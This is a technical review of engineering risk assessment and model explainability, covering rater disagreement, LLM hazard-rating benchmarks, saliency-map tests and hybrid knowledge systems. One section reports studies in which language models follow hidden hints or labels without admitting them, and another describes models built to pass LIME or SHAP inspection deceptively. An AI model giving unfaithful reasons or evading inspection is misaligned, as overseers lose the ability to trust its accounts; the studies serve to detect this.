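Radiotherapy departments have published the scores that individuals gave before the scores were agreed in a meeting or averaged. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, from a UK centre, individual ratings for 17 of the 34 failure modes varied by more than 5 points on at least one of the three scales. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, the highest RPN each rater gave ranged from 90 to 420. Averaging hides this spread. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest individual RPN was 300, but the highest average was 142.

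Some results are more encouraging. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface-guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and therapists gave statistically different RPNs to only 12% of the failure modes, although comparing two professions can miss disagreement within each. In *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, physicists at several institutions initially disagreed because they interpreted the failure descriptions differently. Their scores varied less after they rewrote the descriptions as concrete scenarios. Clearer descriptions would presumably help a model too, since its input is the same text.

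Raters can agree and still be wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two antibiotic analyses with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, which neither team had thought of. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected about one a year. Incident reports are an imperfect standard, because staff don't report everything and a person who reports an incident already knows how it ended. The sample was also too small for a useful test of correlation.

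Vehicle engineers also disagree. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, split 12 practitioners with functional-safety experience into three groups and asked them to rate two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. For a pod that drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, one group chose ASIL A, one chose B and one chose C. After the organisers reshuffled the groups, two chose C and the third chose quality management (QM), which carries no ISO 26262 requirements.

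The organisers then handed out rules that tied severity and controllability to speed, distance and time to collision. In the next round, the groups again gave three different ASILs for each event. In the last round, all three groups rated the other event, unintended braking, ASIL A, but the rules had increased the variation in their controllability ratings. Khastgir and colleagues also describe commercial pressure to assign low ASILs, because higher ones make development more expensive. A model trained on past assessments could also learn this bias towards low ratings.

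These results limit what a high test score can mean. If a model matches one team's ratings on 95% of the rows, but a second competent team would have rated half the rows differently, the model has learned the first team's habits very well. Its score doesn't show whether its ratings are better than the second team's.

### Nine language models on 3,000 vehicle hazards

The models above learned from one company's records. Large language models are already trained on general text, so an engineer can ask them for a rating directly. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests them on 3,000 HARA cases from the car industry. In every case, the malfunction is that the vehicle produces drive force when it shouldn't. The situations differ in manoeuvre, road, weather, visibility, speed and the position of other road users.

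Certified engineers had rated the cases in company workshops. For the benchmark, two functional-safety engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. This agreement was much higher than in the pod experiment, but the task was easier because the reviewers were checking existing ratings rather than rating the cases from scratch.

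Wu and colleagues used 1,000 of the cases to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, two sizes of Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. Each model received the details of the situation and three solved examples, and had to rate severity, exposure and controllability. The ISO 26262 table then converted these ratings into an ASIL.

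The main measure is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each level, which keeps a common level from dominating the score. If 90 of 100 events are QM and 10 are ASIL C, a model that always predicts QM has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for QM and 0 for ASIL C, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for ASIL, at 0.261, and gave the right level in 41.5% of cases. As a baseline, Wu and colleagues wrote a few simple rules, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.171. One rule assigns the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and another rates controllability from the distance to the other road user and whether the car has a driver. The study tested nine models with two prompts each, and the rules beat 12 of the 18 sets of results on severity and 13 on controllability, but only 5 on the final ASIL. An engineer can read every step of the rules,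 so a company would need a good reason to replace them with a language model that does worse.

The models were better at naming the people at risk, and most scored above 0.9 out of 1 for completeness. But none scored above 0.2 for describing how the malfunction leads to harm in the given situation. Wu and colleagues found that the descriptions often left out details such as a bend or a slippery surface. In one example, the engineers described the car going downhill towards a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight urban road and left out the distance. The printed scenario doesn't mention a slope, so it is unclear whether the model had that information.

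The engineers in the workshops may have used information that never reached the models, which affects how to interpret the 0.261. Nobody tested how well a fresh group of engineers, given the same details as the models, would match the official ratings. The pod experiment suggests that they could score well below 90%. Stronger language models have appeared since these tests and may do better.

### How written reasoning can lower a rating

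Wu and colleagues ran each model with two prompts. In the first they asked for the answer, and in the second they asked the model to write out its causal reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). Some of the models reason internally with either prompt, so the comparison measures the effect of writing the reasoning down.

The models wrongly rated 14.9% of the ASIL A, B and C cases as QM with the first prompt, and 41.0% with written reasoning. For ASIL C, the highest level in the dataset, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. An engineer who accepted one of these QM ratings would treat the event as needing no safety measures under ISO 26262. For example, the standard highly recommends that developers of ASIL C software test the code against its design model, but this recommendation doesn't apply to software rated QM.

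Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem in several models.

| Model | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, written reasoning | Macro-F1, answer only | Macro-F1, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 21.4% | 0.261 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.2% | 37.7% | 0.217 | 0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.3% | 35.8% | 0.208 | 0.187 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.7% | 44.6% | 0.259 | 0.202 |
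| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 23.7% | 53.3% | 0.178 | 0.247 |

Written reasoning raised accuracy but lowered macro-F1 for GPT-5.4-mini and both DeepSeek models. QM is common in the dataset, so a model that answers QM more often gets more cases right even as it misses more of the hazards that matter. The smaller Qwen model improved on both measures, so written reasoning did not hurt every model's ASIL ratings. It also helped eight of the nine models estimate how quickly the vehicle must respond to a fault.

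Severity and controllability got worse in all nine, and small errors in those ratings can add up in the ASIL table. An event with the highest severity (S3), the highest exposure (E4) and the middle controllability class (C2) is rated ASIL C. Suppose a model writes that the car is moving slowly, that the situation is fairly unusual and that an attentive driver could brake, and lowers each rating by one class, to S2, E3 and C1. The event is then rated QM. Each of the three changes could seem reasonable, so an engineer reading the text might not object to any of them.

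The text can also be true without supporting the rating. Under ISO 26262, C1 means that at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%. "An attentive driver could brake" is compatible with all three, so choosing between them requires evidence about how drivers react.

This explanation is only a possibility, because Wu and colleagues did not test why the ratings fell. In their published example of a controllability error, the model's ratings were instead higher than the engineers'. A pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers chose C1 and ASIL B, while the model chose C3 and ASIL D. The model's written reasoning also may not show how it arrived at its rating, which researchers test separately by other means.

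### Other tests of language models

Including classification rules in the prompt can help when the hazard description contains the information required to apply them. *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) tests six models, including Claude Opus, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-Reasoner, on a rating scheme for machine safety. The scheme assigns a level from a to e based on whether the harm is slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether the worker can avoid the hazard. When the prompt included the rules, the models were almost perfectly accurate on hazards worded like those in the standard and became reliable on engineers' own free-text descriptions.

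Open-ended reasoning made the results less stable and took two to ten times as long. It tended to raise the ratings, whereas in the vehicle benchmark it lowered many to QM, so a company can't correct for this by adding a fixed safety margin. The machine-safety scheme has only two options for each question, so a model that has the rules has much less to judge than in a HARA. Vehicle engineers with a rule set still disagreed about the pod because they had to interpret how the rules applied.

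Models can also detect when one reading exceeds its limit but miss a dangerous combination of readings. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios. When one sensor exceeded its limit, the models scored between 0.975 and 1. When several sensors read high but each stayed below its own limit, the models gave no precautionary warning and scored between 0 and 0.208 on one of the measures. Many engineering hazards arise this way, from two or three conditions that are each acceptable alone but dangerous together.

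Tests on complete FMEA tables are older and rely more on opinion. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 produce tables for six consumer products in November 2023, including fire extinguishers, window blinds and bath toys, and asked product-safety professionals to judge them. The model was better at suggesting failure modes and remedies than at the rest of the work, which contained errors, inconsistencies and often generic advice. Current models are far more capable, so the result is mainly a reason to test how well a model lists failures separately from how well it rates them.

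Researchers have also tried language models on hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), in which a team works through a process and asks what would happen if a condition such as flow or pressure deviated from the design. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used a portable water-production system to test whether careful prompting can support the early stages of hazard identification. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) recommends better prompts, training on specialist material and stronger reasoning to make such studies more reliable.

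*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compares cybersecurity risk scores from 0 to 10 given by 50 professionals with those given by five models, including ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models consistently gave lower scores than the professionals. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, which assumes that the professionals were right. That assumption may be wrong, since people's ratings can also differ widely, as when the hospital teams expected failures to recur far more often than the staff who reported them did.

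## Tests of whether an explanation reports what the model used

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model based row A's severity on the danger to the worker or on the station's name, and a post-hoc explanation may be wrong about it. Researchers can test such explanations without human subjects by changing the record or the model and checking whether the results match what the explanation implied.

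SHAP is one of several methods they test. Another is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates the model near a single record. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, set out the steps. For row B's occurrence rating, a program would make many altered copies of the greasing record, with different numbers of blocked nozzles and different cleaning intervals, and get the model's rating for each. It would then fit a simple formula to those ratings:

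occurrence ≈ β₀ + β₁ × blockages + β₂ × hours between cleanings

Copies that are more similar to the original get more weight. The weight of a copy at distance d is exp(−d²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are the explanation, and they describe the model only as well as the simple formula fits it near row B.

For images and sensor signals, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours each pixel or reading by its importance. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calculates these maps in several ways. The simplest method measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these sensitivities along a path from a blank input to the real one. Occlusion covers a small patch and measures how much the output changes.

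### Removing what the explanation names

If an explanation names the inputs a model used, removing them should change the output a lot. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied this deletion test to models that predict how many cycles a jet engine has left, using NASA's simulated engine data. The researchers ranked the sensor readings by importance, set the top fifth to zero, which was each sensor's average on the scale they used, and measured how far the prediction moved for 40 test engines.

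| Explanation | Change in predicted life after deletion | Agreement after adding 5% noise | Agreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 36 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention weights | 13 cycles | 0.98 | not measured |

Attention weights are the weights a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, puts on different moments in the signal. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that engineers should not use them to identify a sensor. This follows from how they built the map, which gives every sensor the same weight at a given moment. The 13 cycles are weaker evidence, because the attention weights came from a Transformer and the other two maps came from a different type of network, so the difference in networks may explain part of the gap.

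The two agreement columns are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order. All three maps barely changed when the researchers added noise to the readings, including the one that did worst on deletion, so stability under noise is no evidence that a map shows what the model used. Retraining the network from a different random start changed the maps much more. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that anyone who puts such a map next to a work order also file the model's accuracy, the deletion results and the agreement after retraining.

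The deletion test needs a comparison, because removing any fifth of the readings will change the prediction somewhat. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) reports that hiding the parts of the vibration record that the map highlighted changed the classifier's confidence more than hiding random parts did.

A harder problem is that an input with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effect of changing the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. A 2019 method addressed the problem by removing the highlighted inputs from every record and training a new model. If the new model is nearly as accurate, those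 inputs were not essential. According to the summary in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular explanation methods chose inputs no better than chance. But a retrained model can use a substitute for a removed input, such as the hours spent clearing nozzles in place of the number of blockages.

### Randomising the model and planting false cues

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that changes the model instead of the input. The test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and redraws the saliency map. If the map looks the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. A second version retrains the network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did well on other measures but were independent of both the weights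 and the training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that this result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture held two objects and only one determined the label. A company that wants to rely on a method should therefore run the check on its own model and data. Passing rules out only the worst case, a map unrelated to the model.

Testers who plant a false cue in the data know in advance what a correct explanation should show. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) added a bright pixel to the corner of every test image of one class, and a meaningless word such as "peach" to 95% of the test sentences of one class. The cue was only in the test data, so a model that had learned the real task should not rely on it. An explanation that highlights the pixel reflects a pattern in the test data that played no part in the model's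 training.

### What two bearing studies found

Machines with rotating shafts have published vibration data and well-understood physics, so researchers can compare an explanation with what an engineer would expect. In a ball bearing, the balls roll between an inner and an outer ring. If the outer ring has a crack, each ball hits it in passing, at a rate of roughly

hits per second = (n / 2) × r × (1 − d / D)

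where n is the number of balls, r the shaft's revolutions per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle that the balls' centres follow. With 8 balls, 25 revolutions per second and d/D of one quarter, the crack takes 75 hits per second. Each hit makes the machine ring at its own resonant frequencies, as a bell keeps its pitch whatever strikes it. The rate of the hits is a sign of the crack, while the pitch belongs mostly to the machine.

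In *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2021), Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues, most of them at the bearing manufacturer SKF, tested which of these a network learns. They trained two networks to sort recordings from a test rig at Case Western Reserve University into 11 kinds of defect and a healthy class. The small network was 94.8% accurate and the large one 96.9%. Each input was a spectrogram, a picture of half a second of vibration with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Grad-CAM, a type of saliency map, highlighted horizontal bands at the frequencies where the rig resonates.

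The researchers then replaced the energy at each frequency in the spectrograms with its average over the half second. This erased the timing of the hits but kept the resonances, and accuracy hardly changed. When they instead gave every frequency the same total energy, which suppressed the resonances and kept the timing, accuracy fell sharply for most classes. The small network also classified random noise, with high confidence, as a particular size of outer-ring defect.

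The first alteration is the stronger evidence, because a network that still works without the timing can't have needed it. A collapse in performance could just mean that the altered pictures were unlike those the network was trained on. The altered signals confirmed what the Grad-CAM map suggested, without relying on Grad-CAM being faithful.

Liefstingh and colleagues got the same pattern on a second rig at SKF, where the overall scores were 0.84 and 0.88. Both networks scored zero on the healthy bearings there, which would not have been visible from the overall scores alone. The researchers conclude that the networks would not work on another machine, or on the same machine in a different configuration. They did not test this, and they accept that a defect can itself shift the resonances, so relying on the resonances may have been partly sound. Even so, the networks resemble the severity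 model that relied on the press station's name, because they were accurate where they were trained for a reason that would probably not hold elsewhere.

Engineers usually have to judge such maps by eye because, as *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out, there is no theoretical value to compare them with. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) used the hit rate as a reference value. They trained three types of network on Paderborn University recordings of healthy bearings and bearings with artificially damaged outer rings, all at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They then tested the networks on real damage from accelerated wear, and on real damage at 900 revolutions per minute, where the hit rate in the example above would fall from 75 to 45 per second. For comparison, they wrote a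 simple rule that reports a fault when enough of the signal's energy is at the expected hit rate and its multiples.

| Model | Precision, real damage | Recall, real damage | Precision, new speed | Recall, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 98.8% | 95.6% | 99.4% | 58.1% |
| LSTM network | 99.1% | 81.4% | 99.6% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected network | 95.8% | 63.9% | 48.7% | 46.2% |
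| Hit-rate rule | 70.1% | 75.1% | 65.7% | 84.4% |

On the training data, all three networks had precision of at least 98% and recall above 99%, so the differences between them did not show in those scores. At the new speed, 45% of the signals came from faulty bearings, so random guessing would have had a precision of about 45%, and the fully connected network did little better.

The explanations did indicate which networks would detect less real damage. Decker and colleagues calculated attributions with four methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, and measured the share of total attribution assigned to the hit rate and its first ten multiples, with a 2% tolerance. On training faults that the simple rule could also detect, the convolutional network had the highest share, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. Their recall on real damage followed the same order.

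With only three models, two orders match by chance one time in six. The comparison also assumes that the attributions are faithful. A low share could mean that the network does not use the hit rate, or that it does and the method failed to detect that use. The agreement of four methods makes the second possibility less likely but does not rule it out. Even the network that relied most on the right frequencies missed 42% of the faults at the new speed.

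### Disagreement, concealment and missed cues

Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. The paper argues that such disagreement means little unless the methods share a baseline and alter the inputs in the same way, because otherwise they measure different quantities. For example, when Maged and colleagues used simulated fault data from ten sensors, LIME and a random forest's own importance scores ranked the sensors differently, but LIME described one record and the forest's scores described all of them. An engineer who sees two different rankings therefore needs to know what each one measures before deciding that one is wrong.

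Some of the disagreement is noise. LIME creates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same record can differ. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), running LIME again changed the ranking of inputs more than recoding one input into bands did. This noise is easy to detect by running the method twice. Disagreement can also come from the type of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), models of different types made the same predictions but got different SHAP values. Two such explanations could both be faithful, as with the retrained models that Caraker and colleagues studied.

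Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose. LIME and some versions of SHAP query the model with artificial records, and Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can build a model that behaves acceptably on those records but uses other information on real ones. A supplier who knows which explanation method a customer uses could in principle pass the customer's inspection this way. Testing the model on real records that differ in one respect is harder to evade.

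Explanations can also fail when nobody has designed the model to mislead. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on planted cues and found that post-hoc explanations were poor at revealing a cue that the user did not already suspect, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. The bearing researchers had an advantage because they knew that a test rig has resonances and could recognise the bands.

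### Written reasons from language models

The reasons a language model writes for its rating can also be plausible without being faithful. Researchers usually test this by adding a cue that should not matter, checking whether the answer changes, and looking for the cue in the stated reasons.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models followed misleading features of a prompt without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions with hints towards a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash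 to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The lowest rate for any type of hint was 35.5%, when the model was told in the prompt that it had given the same answer before. A company that shows a model last year's FMEA and asks for new ratings gives it a similar hint.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A second way of classifying the same answers gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A company that files only the final justification for a rating may therefore discard the text that shows what actually influenced the rating.

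Experiments in which a model gives a verdict and a short reason are closer to severity rating. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o chose the better of two answers to each of 100 questions. When the first answer was labeled as from 2025 and the second as from 1950, the model chose the first 72% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the first 42% of the time. None of its reasons mentioned the dates. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models, all now several generations old. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on factual questions, but swapping the labels still moved its choices by 32 percentage points. When a reason does mention an influence like this, an engineer can at least object to it.

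The reasoning may also be too general to support one answer over another. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where the same model gave opposite answers to the same question, and found that most models wrote very similar reasoning for both. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), language models rated the urgency of emergency patients. Altering parts of the conversation showed that the ratings depended on the patient's opening complaint, and further evidence did not improve them. The title of a failure record could have a similar effect on a severity rating, even if the justification mentions many other details.

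There is better news in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had other models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and calculated

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

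The gain is the share of errors that the explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, so a model's own explanation seems to contain some information about itself that other models lack.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors, with a rate of about 7% for the leading models. The questions were yes-or-no and covered subjects such as heart disease and income, so the rate for severity ratings could be quite different. At 7%, a 300-row FMEA would have 21 rows with misleading justifications. An engineer approving row A can't determine from an average rate whether its justification is one of them.

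Having a model record its evidence before it gives a verdict may make the verdict depend less on misleading labels. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small models compare summaries under false labels and then revealed the true labels. Models that gave a verdict directly changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. Asking them to consider fixed criteria first made almost no difference. When they had to write notes with quoted evidence and then score from those notes alone, they changed the verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases. For row A, the equivalent would be having the model quote what the record contains about injury before it gives a severity.

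The engineer can then test the justification by running the model again without the quoted danger and once more with a different station name. She should otherwise use the same prompt each time, because asking for written reasoning can itself lower the ratings, as it did in Wu and colleagues' vehicle tests.

### Faithful explanations that don't help

An explanation can pass these tests and still be useless to an engineer. Decker and colleagues first calculated attributions for 16,000 moments in each vibration signal, and no pattern was visible in them. The attributions became readable only after the researchers converted them into the frequencies that bearing engineers use. This worked because physics predicts which frequencies matter, but there is no comparable formula for which words in a repair note should determine a severity rating.

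Engineers can read other explanations but have nothing to check them against. For faults that the simple rule could not detect, the bearing networks put little weight on the hit rate and used other features of the signal. Some of those features evidently help detect faults, since the convolutional network found 96% of the real faults and the rule found 75%. But they could be signs of damage that engineers have not described, or peculiarities of the 17 bearings in the dataset.

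Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better explanations cannot settle this kind of question. They describe a model that diagnoses illness from the patient's position in chest X-rays. If sick patients are positioned differently in every hospital that supplies data, the model passes every accuracy test, and a perfect explanation of it describes only the model. An X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would settle the matter. Someone has to create that case deliberately, which requires knowing enough about the disease to see that this case is needed. For the severity model, the equivalent case would be the same dangerous clip at a different station.

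Human reviewers may not be able to settle it either. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), three trained graduate students checked 359 claims a language model made in explaining its ratings of patients' symptoms. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.42 on whether the patient's words supported a claim and 0.58 on whether the model had drawn the right inference. It was only 0.04 on whether the severity rating was too high, too low or about right, and the researchers dropped that question. FMEA teams can rate against published criteria, which should help, but an engineer who confirms that the record mentions a flying clip has not confirmed that the rating of 9 is right.

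## Demonstrations of systems built on explicit engineering knowledge

The methods tested so far explain a model after training. Developers can instead build part of the system from knowledge engineers have already written down, such as parts lists, failure chains and rating criteria, which they can read directly. Such a hybrid system usually still contains learned numbers, so how much of a ranking an engineer can check depends on where the system uses those numbers.

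### Storing failures as a graph

An ontology is a formal vocabulary for a field. For FMEA, it might state that every failure mode belongs to a process step, has at least one cause and leads to at least one effect. A knowledge graph stores particular facts in those terms, each as two things and the relation between them. *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (Bahr, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cold solder joint, which occurs at the soldering step, is caused by inadequate heating and results in an intermittent connection. In the paper's design, the severity rating belongs to the effect, the occurrence rating to the cause, and the detection rating to the measure that controls the cause.

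For row B, the graph would record that the nozzle is part of the greasing device, that a blocked nozzle leaves a bearing short of grease, and that a dry bearing leads to rework. A program can follow these links in either direction. An engineer can ask for every failure that a blocked nozzle causes, or for every part that has no failure mode recorded yet. Both questions are hard to answer from a spreadsheet in which one team wrote "dry bearing" and another wrote "insufficient lubrication".

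The graph can also test a learned model's output. Younus and colleagues describe systems in which a model predicts severity and rules in the ontology check whether the prediction fits the known chain of causes and effects. If a rule requires a severity of at least 9 whenever an effect includes injury, the program rejects a prediction of 5 for row A's flying clip. But the rules catch only predictions that contradict the stored knowledge, so a rule that allows anything from 3 to 6 for rework would accept both the correct 5 for row B and a wrong prediction of 3.

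### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event, through AND and OR gates, to the basic failures that can produce it. For row B, the event might be that a motor with a dry bearing leaves the line undetected. This requires a dry bearing AND a missed check, and a dry bearing requires a blocked nozzle OR a drop in grease pressure. Suppose that for each motor the probability is 0.2% for a blocked nozzle, 0.1% for a pressure drop and 2% for a missed check. Then

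P = [1 − (1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.001)] × 0.02 ≈ 0.00006

or about 60 motors in a million. In a hybrid version, a learned model supplies one of these inputs, for instance by estimating the chance of a blockage from the pump's pressure signal. Gheraibia, Kabir and colleagues, whose *Safety + AI* (2019) is among the works that Younus and colleagues cite, join the two differently. Their model learns what normal operation looks like, and when readings depart from it, the program searches the fault tree for an explanation.

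An engineer can check the gates without knowing anything about the model, and a mistake in them can matter more than an error in a learned number. If the true chance of a blockage is twice the model's estimate, the answer rises from 60 to about 100 motors in a million. But if the pump and the automatic check run on the same compressed-air supply, a drop in pressure disables both, so a single failure lets dry bearings through and the answer rises to about 1,040 in a million.

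A Bayesian network can represent that shared supply with an extra arrow. Such networks generalise fault trees, as *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) explains, by replacing the fixed AND and OR gates with conditional probabilities. Suppose a blocked nozzle leaves the bearing short of grease in 90% of cases and a pressure drop does so in 50%. When an inspector finds a dry bearing, the program compares the two causes:

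- blocked nozzle: 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018
- pressure drop: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

If we ignore the rare motors in which both causes occur, the probability that the nozzle is the cause is 0.0018/0.0023, or 78%. If the learned probability of a pressure drop were 0.4% instead of 0.1%, the pressure drop would rank first, at 53%. The arrows would be the same in both cases, so an engineer who checked only the diagram would not see why the order had changed.

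The diagram can come from engineering documents. *A Probabilistic Approach to Hierarchical Model-based Diagnosis* (2013) builds one from a system's functional schematic. Each component becomes a small piece of the network, with a variable for its mode (working, or failed in a particular way), and joining the pieces as in the schematic reproduces its constraints exactly. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013) applies a network to an industrial controller and ranks combinations of component failures by their probability given that the whole system has failed. The arrows also reduce the number of probabilities someone has to supply. *Data-driven Risk Management for Requirements Engineering* (2020) models recorded problems in software projects with their causes and effects. In one of its examples, a chain of four two-valued variables needs 8 numbers instead of 16.

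An FMEA table can supply some of this. Brahim, Addouche and colleagues (2019) built a network from a failure table in car-parts production. The cause and effect columns give the arrows, and the occurrence ratings give rough frequencies. But no column records how often a blocked nozzle leaves a bearing short of grease. Someone has to estimate that probability, say 90%, or a model has to learn it from logs, and a dry bearing with five possible causes needs a probability for each of their 32 combinations. So even when the FMEA supplies the whole structure of such a network, the probabilities that determine its ranking may come from other sources.

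### Tracing row B to its source records

A language model can also answer from stored entries and cite them, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. A program finds the entries most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. An engineer who asks for a rating receives a number and the entries cited for it.

Suppose such a system rates the occurrence of row B. People entered the failure chain and set the severity and detection ratings. The model searches a repair log covering 20,000 motors and cites 40 entries about blocked nozzles. That is a rate of 0.2%, which corresponds to an occurrence rating of 6.

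| Link | Content for row B | How an engineer can check it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Nozzle on the greasing device | Look at the parts list or the machine | Verifiable |
| Component to failure mode | Blocked nozzle leaves the bearing short of grease | Block a nozzle and weigh the grease | Verifiable |
| Failure mode to effect | Some motors need rework off the line | Read the rework log | Verifiable |
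| Effect to severity | 5 | Compare with the published criteria | Verifiable |
| Control to detection | 4 | Read the test results for the automatic check | Verifiable |
| Cause to occurrence | 6 | Count the blockages independently | Learned |
| Occurrence to source records | 40 log entries | Read them and search for others | Learned |
| Ratings to priority | RPN of 120, Medium | Multiply, or use the lookup table | Verifiable |

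Suppose the engineer reads the 40 entries and finds that 30 describe routine cleaning of nozzles that were not blocked. The remaining 10 give a rate of 0.05%, which corresponds to a rating of 5. Row B's RPN then falls from 120 to 100, below row A's 108, and its Action Priority drops from Medium to Low. All 40 citations pointed to real records about the right part, but 30 did not support the rating.

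If operators logged another 60 blockages as "dry bearing" and the search missed them, the engineer could not tell by reading the 40 citations. She would have to search the log herself or compare the total with an independent figure, such as the number of motors sent for rework.

### The battery-line study

Bahr and colleagues, several of whom worked at BMW, built a retrieval system for an FMEA of the company's high-voltage battery production. It uses a graph with 3,107 nodes and 4,576 relations. GPT-4 translates a user's question into the graph's query language. If the query returns nothing, the program searches for entries whose text is similar in meaning to the question. GPT-4 then writes the answer, and the user can click to see what the program retrieved. When the system ranks the failure modes of a welding step by RPN, it sorts numbers that people have already entered, and it does not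 predict ratings itself.

The researchers wrote test questions with FMEA experts and compared the system with two simpler versions. One question was how many failure effects had a severity above 5, and the correct answer was 14. Context recall is the share of statements in the correct answer that the retrieved material supports. Context precision is higher when relevant material comes near the top of the retrieved results.

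| Version | Context recall | Context precision | Answer to the severity question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search over the table | 0.17 | 0.29 | 3 |
| Text search over the graph | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Graph query, with text search as a fallback | 0.46 | 0.82 | 14 |

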